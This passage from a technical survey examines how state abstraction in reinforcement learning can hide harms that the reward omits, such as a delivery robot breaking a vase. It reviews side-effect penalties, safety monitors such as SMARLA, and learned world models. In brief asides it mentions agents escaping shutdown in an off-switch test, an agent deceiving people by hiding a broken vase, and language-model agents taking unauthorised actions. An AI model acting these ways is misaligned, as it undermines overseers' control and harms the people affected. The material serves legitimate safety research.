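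The same reward over the full state would have prevented this, so here the abstraction caused the harm. It also no longer preserves value, since the robot loses 1.29 whenever the vase is intact, or 0.645 on average. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the best action at the start now depends on whether the vase is intact, and even the coarsest of the five rules forbids merging states with different best actions. The bound that Abel and colleagues prove for approximate merging is too loose to be useful here. The action values in the cell differ by up to 3, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the bound allows a loss of $2 \times 3 / 0.1^2 = 600$, while a delivery can earn at most 10.

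The abstraction causes this harm only for some penalties. When the vase is intact half the time, the range is from 1.71 to 3.42:

- Below 1.71, a planner with the full state also breaks the vase. With a penalty of 1, for example, the hall is worth 8. Either the penalty is too low or the owner really does prefer a faster delivery.
- Above 3.42, the planner over cells always takes the detour. The vase is safe, but the robot loses 1.71 whenever the vase was already broken.

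The plan also depends on how often the vase is intact. With a penalty of 3 and an intact vase in 60% of deliveries, the average penalty rises to 1.8, the hall is worth 7.2, and the robot always takes the detour. The robot's behaviour can change this percentage. If it keeps breaking vases and the owner is slow to replace them, fewer deliveries start with an intact vase, which lowers the average penalty and makes the hall look better.

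The abstract model can use the worst state in each cell rather than an average. A planner using that model would subtract the full 3 for entering the hall, value the hall at 6 and take the detour.

In a simulator, a designer can find out whether the reward or the abstraction causes a harm by planning over the full state with the same reward. The harm comes from the reward if it persists and from the abstraction if it disappears.

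### What can be repaired later

If the abstraction also recorded the vase's condition, it would have 12 cells instead of 6. There are four cases, depending on whether the abstraction records the condition and whether breakage is penalised. The table uses a penalty of 3 and a vase that is intact half the time.

| Does the reward include the harm? | Does the abstract state record the vase? | What happens to an intact vase | Repair |
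|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The robot avoids it | None |
| Yes | No | The robot breaks it | Split the cells |
| No | Yes | The robot breaks it | Add a penalty, or a check on the vase's condition |
| No | No | The robot breaks it | Split the cells, and add a penalty or a check |

The easiest failure to fix is a harm that the abstract state records but the reward omits. Once the owner complains, the designer can add a penalty for the harm and plan again over the same 12 cells. A safety filter, which accepts a proposed action or replaces it with a safe fallback, would also work without changing the reward.

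If the reward includes the harm but the cells do not record the vase, anyone who checks the reward logs can at least detect the failure. The same move from the same cell sometimes incurs a penalty of 3 and sometimes no penalty. In a deterministic world, bisimulation rules out such variation, so the cell must be too coarse.

If both the reward and the abstract state omit the vase, the logged rewards and transitions match the six-cell model exactly, and the owner learns of the problem by finding the vase broken. Adding a penalty of 3 at that point is not enough, because the planner still averages it over the cell. The designer must also split the cells, which is possible only if the sensors capture the vase.

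Recording every fact that might matter someday would bring back the growth in the number of states that abstraction is meant to avoid.

### Objectives that omit what people value

Putting every harm into the reward, the other half of the repair, also has limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions to contracts, which rarely cover every situation because complete contracts are costly or impossible to write, some terms are too hard to enforce, and the parties learn new things after signing. They argue that, for similar reasons, designers routinely cannot specify a perfect reward and should plan for a lasting gap between the reward and what people want.

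*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that optimises an incomplete objective. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes that people value, such as the diversity of a news feed, and people's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost function $C$ also rises with every attribute. The agent maximises a proxy for $U$ that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes.

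They first prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score better. This happens even if the agent has no preference for lowering the omitted attributes, as long as it has a use for the resources that sustain them.

One of their examples is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 18. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total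 of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the agent ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, which lowers utility to about 14.1.

The final state need not be worse than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that harm is guaranteed under two conditions. The first is that for every level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete proxy that meets these conditions eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level. Conversely, they prove that without compactness, an agent can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

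In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this result shows only what would happen if the lowest levels were low enough. In one example, utility is $x + y$, neither attribute can go below zero, and $2^x + 2^y$ can be at most 20. Maximising $x$ alone gives a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who starts with 3 of each attribute but a gain for someone who starts with 2 of each. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can clearly do damage in those cases too.

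Neth proposes two other conditions in place of compactness:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best feasible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest level. Optimising the proxy then never reaches the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its lowest level now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

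With the vase valued at 3, the delivery robot meets a simple version of Minimal Balance but not of Actual Balance. The best outcome is to deliver the parcel and leave the vase intact, but delivering the parcel and breaking the vase is worth 6, still better than no delivery. If the vase were an heirloom worth more than any parcel, Actual Balance would hold as well.

Unlike the vase, which has no effect on how much reward the robot can earn, the omitted attributes in this model, diversity and well-being, use resources that the recommender could spend on revenue. A value-preserving abstraction therefore cannot ignore them completely. In the recommender example, however, only their combined resource use affects the proxy, so the abstract state could record only that total and still lead to the best proxy score. It would not show whether the resources come from diversity or from well-being.

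#### The remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies work in their model, assuming compactness and smooth functions with $U$ concave and $C$ convex. In one, the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, and a suitable proxy then rises and falls exactly with utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

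They also consider a human who can change the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the agent could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the human can react. The best guarantee is a gain of zero, from switching the agent off immediately. They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise one in the proxy.

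The human should then choose attributes by their sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

If the proxy contains the $J$ most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility. In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$, so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. Revenue and engagement both start at 3 and are the right choice for the proxy until they are more plentiful than diversity and well-being, so the human has to change the proxy by then. If the agent moves slowly enough between updates, utility keeps improving until the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

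Combining the two approaches brings the agent to the best state. At each step, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others constant.

Neth points out that people use proxies because some things are hard to measure, but this combined remedy requires measuring every attribute and its effect on utility. A less demanding approach is to stop whenever things seem to get worse, then look for a better proxy. This still requires noticing the decline, and the decline may come late or have other causes.

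The remedies also conflict with an abstraction built for the original proxy. The agent needs a way to track diversity in order to hold it constant. If the human later adds well-being to the proxy, the abstract state has to include well-being, even though the original proxy did not require it. If it doesn't, the remedy fails in the same way as the penalty on the vase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the agent must not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy, but a delivery robot that plans over positions alone cannot account for even a request to wait.

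### When reward and harm go together

In many tasks, harm also reduces reward. For example, a car that crashes receives no further reward, and a robot that falls down the stairs fails to make its delivery. One can therefore argue that an abstraction built to preserve value will usually preserve information about danger too.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for this. It presents a monitor that predicts whether a trained agent is about to violate a safety requirement. The monitor sorts the agent's estimates of its optimal action values into intervals of width $d$ and merges states as in Abel's method. Zolfagharian and colleagues rejected merging states by best action as too coarse for safety, and they rejected bisimulation because it needs a model of the environment.

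One monitor uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability of a safety violation from the abstract states the agent visits. Its training data came from episodes with various starting states, each labelled safe or unsafe. While the agent runs, the monitor updates its estimate at every step and raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

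They tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes of each of three standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a violation occurs if the cart moves too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill without crossing the left border. In Highway Driving, the agent must avoid collisions.

| Task | Ground states seen | Abstract states | Violations predicted | False alarms |
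|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 424,962 | 1,659 | 99 of 99 | 11 |
| Mountain-Car | 247,035 | 13,171 | 132 of 132 | 2 |
| Highway Driving | 115,730 | 136 | 40 of 59 | 46 |

The alarms usually came early, with an average of 71% of the episode remaining in Cart-Pole, 77% in Mountain-Car and 45% in Highway Driving. The Cart-Pole result is impressive because a falling pole also ends the episode but does not count as a violation, so the monitor could not succeed simply by predicting that the agent would stop earning reward.

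The monitor did worse in Highway Driving, where it missed almost a third of the collisions and more than half of its alarms were false. Counting how often the agent visited each abstract state, instead of recording only whether it did, improved overall accuracy later in the episode but raised the number of false alarms to 67. When Zolfagharian and colleagues recorded only which abstract states appeared, accuracy fell once the interval width $d$ exceeded 0.3 in Cart-Pole, 0.6 in Highway Driving or 1,000 in Mountain-Car. Very narrow intervals also reduced accuracy, because they gave the classifier too many abstract states to learn from.

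In all three tasks, however, the reward already reflects the harm. Cart-Pole gives a reward of 1 for every step, and leaving the permitted range ends the episode. Mountain-Car gives a penalty of 200 for crossing the border, and Highway Driving gives a penalty of 10, before rescaling, for a collision. The results therefore show that action values can carry information about a harm that affects the reward, but they provide little evidence about harms that the reward omits.

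SMARLA's method would fail for the delivery robot without a penalty. The optimal action values at the start are 9 for entering the hall, 8.1 for staying put and 7.29 for the detour, whether or not the vase is already broken. An episode that breaks a vase therefore passes through the same abstract states as one that finds it already broken, and the classifier can only learn how often vases break overall. With a penalty of 3, entering the hall is worth 6 if the vase is intact and 9 if it is already broken, so intervals of width 1 would separate the two cases. This works only if the agent's action values depend on the full state. An agent that plans over the six cells has a single value of 7.5 for entering the hall, so a monitor of its action values could not tell the two cases apart.

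No one seems to have since independently tested SMARLA on a task with a harm that the reward doesn't penalize. The closest later evidence concerns a different kind of abstraction, a latent state learned from images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) compared a safety filter that used such a latent state with one that used the true state. The latent-state filter kept the system safe from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for the other filter. A compressed state can therefore retain almost everything a safety filter needs, but in later simulated experiments by Mootz and colleagues, an encoder dropped an obstacle that was visible in its images.

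Even where reward and harm are correlated, the correlation may not hold under optimisation. Neth notes that two quantities can be correlated under ordinary conditions but stop being correlated once an agent strongly optimises one of them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this happens because the agent takes resources from whatever the proxy omits. SMARLA's tests do not cover this possibility, since the same trained agent produced both the training and test episodes. An agent trained further on the same reward might find a high-reward way of causing harm that appears in neither set.

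## Measuring side effects on a compressed state

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, holding every omitted attribute constant, requires a list of those attributes. A general side-effect penalty is an attempt to do without the list. The designer charges the agent for changing its surroundings, whatever the change is, and keeps the task reward so that the agent still makes the changes its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

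$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. An agent told to make an omelette can then still break eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it has no reason to break a vase for a slightly shorter path.

An agent that plans over abstracted states may have to compute $d$ from a description that leaves out the vase.

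### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure damage by the states that the agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 1$, this is the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

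$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right).$$

A simpler penalty would measure only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues show the difference with two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so a penalty based on the fraction of states lost is 1/2. Breaking the other puts a third state out of reach and adds 1/4.

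The choice of baseline also affects the agent's behavior. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted from doing nothing since the start, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoids both problems. Because some damage comes later, the method also compares what would follow each option if the agent did nothing from then on.

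For the delivery robot, we ignore the owner's request and count only the 12 combinations of position and vase condition as states. We assume that the robot can drive on after a delivery, since the house is still there. Otherwise, delivering the parcel would itself put nearly every state out of reach. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach 11 of the 12 states, all except the hall with an intact vase. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only the 6 states with a broken vase. Entering the hall while the vase is intact therefore puts 5 states out of reach and, with $\gamma_r = 1$, has a penalty of $5/12$, or about 0.42. All other moves have no penalty, including entering the hall when the vase is already broken.

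The hall is now worth $9 - 5\beta/12$ when the vase is intact, and the detour is worth 7.29. If $\beta$ is above about 4.1, a robot that plans over the 12 states protects an intact vase and still takes the short route past a broken one, without needing any instructions about vases.

Over the six position cells, the robot can reach every cell both before and after the vase breaks, so the penalty is zero and increasing $\beta$ has no effect. With discounting at $\gamma_r = 0.9$, every move adds 0.045 to the penalty because it takes the robot further from three of the six positions. The hall route takes two moves and the detour takes four, so the side-effect penalty favours the hall route, which breaks the vase.

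Partial compression can bring back the flaw of the simpler penalty. If the abstract state for the two vases records only whether at least one is broken, the agent still receives a penalty of 1/2 for breaking the first vase but no further penalty for breaking the second.

A designer could compute the penalty from the 12 states in a simulator and apply it to a robot that plans over 6. The planner would then average the penalty over each cell, as it does with an explicit penalty for breaking the vase, and could still break intact vases that a planner with the full state would avoid.

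The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond small grid worlds. They suggest using a set of representative states instead, but this can miss damage by chance. Three states drawn at random from the robot's 12 have about a 16% chance of including none of the five that matter. For large state spaces, Krakovna and colleagues also define a version that gives partial credit, $e^{-\delta}$, for reaching a state at distance $\delta$ from the target. The result then depends on how distance is measured. If $\delta$ is nearly zero between a room with an intact vase and the same room with a broken one, breaking the vase adds almost no penalty.

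### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the target states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue these other rewards, compared with doing nothing (written $\varnothing$):

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

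Here $Q_i$ is the optimal action value for auxiliary reward $R_i$, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward for each state and a penalty only for decreases in $Q_i$.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random number between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary reward. They used 30 such rewards by default, but five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. A version that planned nine steps ahead passed all five tests, which included not bumping into a person and not disabling an off-switch. To pass the off-switch test, the agent must be penalised for gains as well as losses in its ability to pursue these rewards, because escaping shutdown makes it better able to pursue almost any reward.

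A random reward over the robot's 12 states almost always gives different values to two states that differ only in whether the vase is intact. For example, an auxiliary reward could be 1 for every step on which the vase is intact. With a discount factor of 0.9, its action value at the start is 10 for staying put and 1 for entering the hall. This reward cannot be defined over the six cells, because any reward defined over cells has the same value in both states of a cell. A penalty computed from such rewards therefore covers only the robot's change of position.

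The auxiliary rewards must depend on the vase, or on something the vase affects. If they depend only on position, calculating the action values from the full state does not help, because the vase has no effect on where the robot can go.

### Rewarding possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want another task done in the same place. Each possible future task $i$ is to reach one goal state. The agent receives an extra reward for remaining able to do these tasks,

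$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right],$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps to the goal and $F$ is the probability of each task, here equal for all states. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the average value of the 12 future tasks is 0.73 after a delivery by the detour and 0.43 after a delivery through the hall that breaks the vase. Over six cells, there are only six future tasks, all about where to drive. "Put flowers in the vase" is no longer a possible task, and the average is 0.86 on either route.

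This basic version also gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person, because if the person eats it, future tasks that involve the food become impossible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give credit for a task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable under a baseline policy such as doing nothing. In deterministic worlds, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They run the baseline from the beginning of the episode because a step-by-step baseline can miss delayed harm. In their example, an agent opens a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the step-by-step comparison gives the agent no incentive to close the door.

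They compared an exact calculation of $V_i^*$ with an estimate from a neural network that compresses the current state and the goal state into five numbers each. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Environment | No extra reward | Exact future-task reward | Learned approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box that can get stuck in a corner | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
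| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The learned version prevents most of the damage in every environment and is the only version that runs on the largest one. Its failures could be due to compression, but the network also trained for fewer episodes on the two-box task and used a lower discount factor.

### Does impact depend on the state of the world?

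In the 2019 LessWrong post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) argues that an event has impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want, which Turner calls their attainable utility. Turner considers it a mistake to define impact by how much the world changes. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world's state enormously but would not matter to anyone. Losing your keys hardly changes the world and can ruin your day. A $20,000 bonus would feel just as significant to someone who had no idea what anything is made of.

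Even if that is right, how an agent describes the world can still matter. TurnTrout says a way of dividing up the world is fine "as long as it lets you represent what you care about", and that treating everything as a single state would not work. The position-only map does not let the vase's owner represent what they care about.

In a comment on the post, Ricardo Meneghin objects that only an unlimited computer would register the stars as a huge change. Meneghin argues that a useful agent's own representation already leaves out air molecules and gives weight to people if they matter to its goals, so measuring change over that representation gives a good impact measure without extra work. The delivery robot is a counterexample, since its map suits its goal perfectly and omits the vase. Another commenter, jollybard, says that concepts such as "vase" survive a change of worldview because they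 get translated. Translation works between descriptions that contain the same information, but nobody can recover the vase's condition from the robot's current position.

The commenter riceissa argues that measuring impact on people requires a detailed understanding of human values and concepts, while changes in state are easier to measure. Matthew Barnett replies that roughly correct auxiliary rewards may be enough, because attainable utility preservation worked without the correct reward in its set. TurnTrout answers that the theory explains why people find things impactful but does not yet specify what to build.

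John Wentworth (johnswentworth) raises a different problem. People's goals refer to things in their own model of the world, which may be wrong. An agent that preserves what people *expect* to achieve could do so by deceiving them, for example by hiding the broken vase. Turner agrees and adds that such an agent might distract a driver who is about to notice a cliff.

On Turner's account, the broken vase matters because its owner can no longer put flowers in it. But the robot's penalty is computed from the robot's own attainable utilities, and over six cells, breaking the vase lowers none of these. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that both attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options.

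The approach has an advantage over counting changes to listed objects because it can indirectly detect harms that reduce the agent's own options. If shards from the vase permanently blocked the hall, an auxiliary reward for visiting the hall would become harder to earn. A penalty computed from a state that included the shards would then reflect the damage, even if no auxiliary reward involved vases. A harm that affects only the owner still has to be represented in the auxiliary rewards.

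### A one-number encoding in SafeLife

Experiments can partly settle whether indirect effects are enough in practice. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a heavily compressed auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, the squares of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, had concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds like SafeLife's.

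The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have been had the agent done nothing. The score is 0 if the agent never disturbs the patterns and rises by about 4 for each one it disturbs.

Random rewards over individual states would take far too long to learn in a game with billions of states. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an encoder to compress the resulting screens to a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. They learned its action values over another million steps, then trained the agent for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty, gradually raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1. The encoding was used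 only to compute the penalty, while the agent chose its actions from a detailed view of the 25-by-25 squares around it.

The table compares this agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
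| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

These are large reductions for a method with no information about green cells, but they vary a lot. The best result comes from the only task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings, and in a separate set of runs on that task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on their training levels. In the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, a crude penalty for any difference from the starting screen reduced side effects about as much or more, though the agent usually earned less reward. In the fourth task, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

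Replacing the encoder with a random projection of the screen onto one number reduced side effects by 48% in the fourth task but had no effect on them when the agent was removing red cells. The learned encoding therefore seems to help, but it does not explain all of the reduction.

For most numbers of training levels, the penalty prevented less damage to the green patterns as the encoding grew from 1 number to 64, even though larger encodings might be expected to preserve more information about the patterns. Turner and colleagues found that auxiliary rewards based on larger encodings were harder to learn, which presumably made the penalty less accurate. When every episode used a new level, however, an encoding of 16 numbers showed promise, while an encoding of one number reduced the agent's reward. They suspect that one number cannot properly encode so many levels. Using four or eight auxiliary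 rewards also did worse than using one, which surprised them. If $\lambda$ was too high, the agent stopped moving.

They did not establish whether the single number tracks the green cells at all. They hypothesize that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of a wide range of rewards, so almost any one of them is enough to detect the damage. This is plausible in SafeLife, where living cells affect their neighbours and a disturbed pattern can change much of the later screen. The hypothesis gives little reason to expect the same for an object like the vase, which affects nothing else on the robot's map.

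Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, took a more direct approach to the same game by training a second agent on SafeLife's side-effect score and penalising the main agent for choosing actions differently from it. The second agent could guide agents on other tasks without retraining, and the results were competitive with subtracting that score from the reward. But the designer must already have decided that green cells matter and be able to count them.

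### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has adapted these penalties to new settings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares the imagined value of each action with that of doing nothing and penalises only harmful changes. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary action values with arbitrary scores, such as ratings from smaller language models, and adjust the penalty's weight as the agent runs. But since the SafeLife comparison of encoding sizes, no one seems to have published a test that varies how much of the state such a penalty depends on.

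Researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents from records of what the agents did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and used fixed rules to check every run for unauthorised actions, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Such actions occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous.

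Those rules work because someone wrote down in advance what each task permitted. Without them, a person or another model has to recognise the side effect. *AgentHorizon* (2026) asked ten models to judge recorded computer tasks and classify the mistakes. GPT-5.5 was the best at recognising side effects, correctly labelling 24.1% of the 232 cases, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. Two models labelled no side effects correctly. A model could have noticed a problem but put it in another category, so these figures understate how often the models detected one.

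## What learned world models keep and discard

In the delivery example, the designer chose whether the abstract state would record the vase. When an agent learns its latent state from images, nobody makes that choice directly. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a measure of error, called the loss, so it favours recording the vase only if that lowers the loss.

Write $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the network that predicts the next latent state, and $y_t$ for the observation:

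$$z_t = E(y_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t).$$

Many systems, including LeWorldModel, plan with the cross-entropy method. They try random action sequences in $P$, refine the best ones, carry out the first few actions and replan. Some score a sequence by its predicted reward, and others by how far the predicted latent state is from that of a goal image. In both cases, a fact missing from $z_t$ cannot change the score.

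### Reconstructing the observation

One option is to train a decoder, another network that reconstructs the image from the latent state, and to penalise differences between the reconstruction and the original. According to Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, a latent state learned this way has to hold every kind of information in the observation, whether or not it affects reward. This is the most promising of the listed objectives for harms that the reward function leaves out.

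The weakness of training a model to reconstruct images is that the error is summed over pixels. A vase that covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 224-by-224 image makes up 0.2% of it, so leaving it out adds less error than blurring the wallpaper. What a model keeps also depends on its capacity. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) compared models of three sizes on a simulated running task. Even the smallest could capture what the task required when the background was plain, but irrelevant features took up most of the capacity when the background was complex.

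Some world models still use reconstruction. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model of the Dreamer 4 type, whose encoder compresses each frame from about 150,000 colour values to 4,096 numbers. The encoder trains without actions or rewards, and a separate network then learns to predict how the latent state changes. That network can produce plausible frames that don't reflect the action taken. The model could therefore represent the vase in its latent state but fail to predict that driving into the hall breaks it.

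### Predicting reward and value

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans using three learned functions. One turns observations into a hidden state, a second predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward, and a third predicts the value and the best action. The training loss measures errors in reward, value and action choice over five imagined steps. MuZero has no decoder, and nothing requires the hidden state to match the true state or to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules.

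Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can be enough. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state, the Bellman update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right],$$

with $a$ drawn from $\pi$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

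Suppose a model of the delivery robot's 12 states, which are combinations of position and vase condition, predicts that the vase never breaks. If the reward has no penalty for breakage, this false model is value equivalent to the real house for every policy and every function that depends only on position. A transition model with 12 states and three actions has 396 free numbers, and predicting positions correctly fixes all but 36 of them. These 36 are the probabilities that the vase is intact after each action in each state, and they can take any value from 0 to 1.

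Adding one more function exposes the error. Let $v$ be 1 if the vase is intact and 0 otherwise. For entering the hall with an intact vase, the update is 0 in the real house but 0.9 in the false model. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies and functions shrinks the class of equivalent models until only the true one remains. But the savings in memory and computation come from keeping the sets of policies and functions small.

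*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists EfficientZero and TD-MPC among the later systems of this type. The theory is still developing. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that predicting cumulative costs can recover a near-optimal latent state for linear systems with quadratic costs. They assume that every direction in which the state can vary eventually affects the cost. A harm that never affects the cost violates this assumption, and their method would scale it to zero because it scales each direction by its contribution to future cost.

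Such a model is also hard to check by looking at its predictions. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded MuZero's hidden states into board positions and found that the positions were sometimes inaccurate, although the system still played at a superhuman level.

### Learned bisimulation distances

Exact bisimulation either merges two states or keeps them apart. A bisimulation distance measures how far they are from being mergeable. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) trains an encoder so that the distance between two latent states matches

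$$d(s_1,s_2) = |r_1 - r_2| + \gamma\, W(P_1, P_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards from the two states and $W$ measures how far apart the distributions of next states are. The original version of this distance has a useful guarantee, which *MICo* (2021) credits to Ferns and colleagues: it bounds the difference in optimal value.

If breaking the vase has no penalty, two states that differ only in whether it is broken have the same current and future rewards. The distance between them is therefore 0, so a perfectly trained encoder gives them the same latent state.

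Adding a penalty helps only under some policies. Wang and colleagues point out that learned versions generally measure distance under the agent's current policy, which loses the original guarantee. With a penalty of 3 and a policy that always takes the hall, the distance between starting with an intact vase and starting with a broken one is 3. If the policy always takes the detour instead, the agent never incurs the penalty and the distance is 0. An agent that learns to avoid the vase may therefore lose the information it would need to use the hall safely once the vase is broken.

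Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found two other faults in the usual bisimulation metric. It defines the reward gap imprecisely, so it cannot separate certain distinct situations, and it relies on preset weights for rewards and next states. Their revision corrects both faults but still compares states by reward and by what follows, so it does not preserve information about the vase, which has no effect on reward.

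### Separating what the agent controls from what affects reward

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The person controls the curtain, and the curtain affects the goal. The weather also affects the goal, but the person can't control it. A distant plane doesn't respond to the person or affect the goal. Opening the curtain frightens a bird resting nearby, but the bird doesn't affect the sunlight. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent can "safely" discard information about things like the bird, because it does not affect the objective.

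Scaring the bird and breaking the vase are both side effects. They belong under "Controllable, no effect on reward" in the table, which is adapted from a comparison of methods.

| Method | Controllable, affects reward | Controllable, no effect on reward | Uncontrollable, affects reward | Uncontrollable, no effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Exact bisimulation | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
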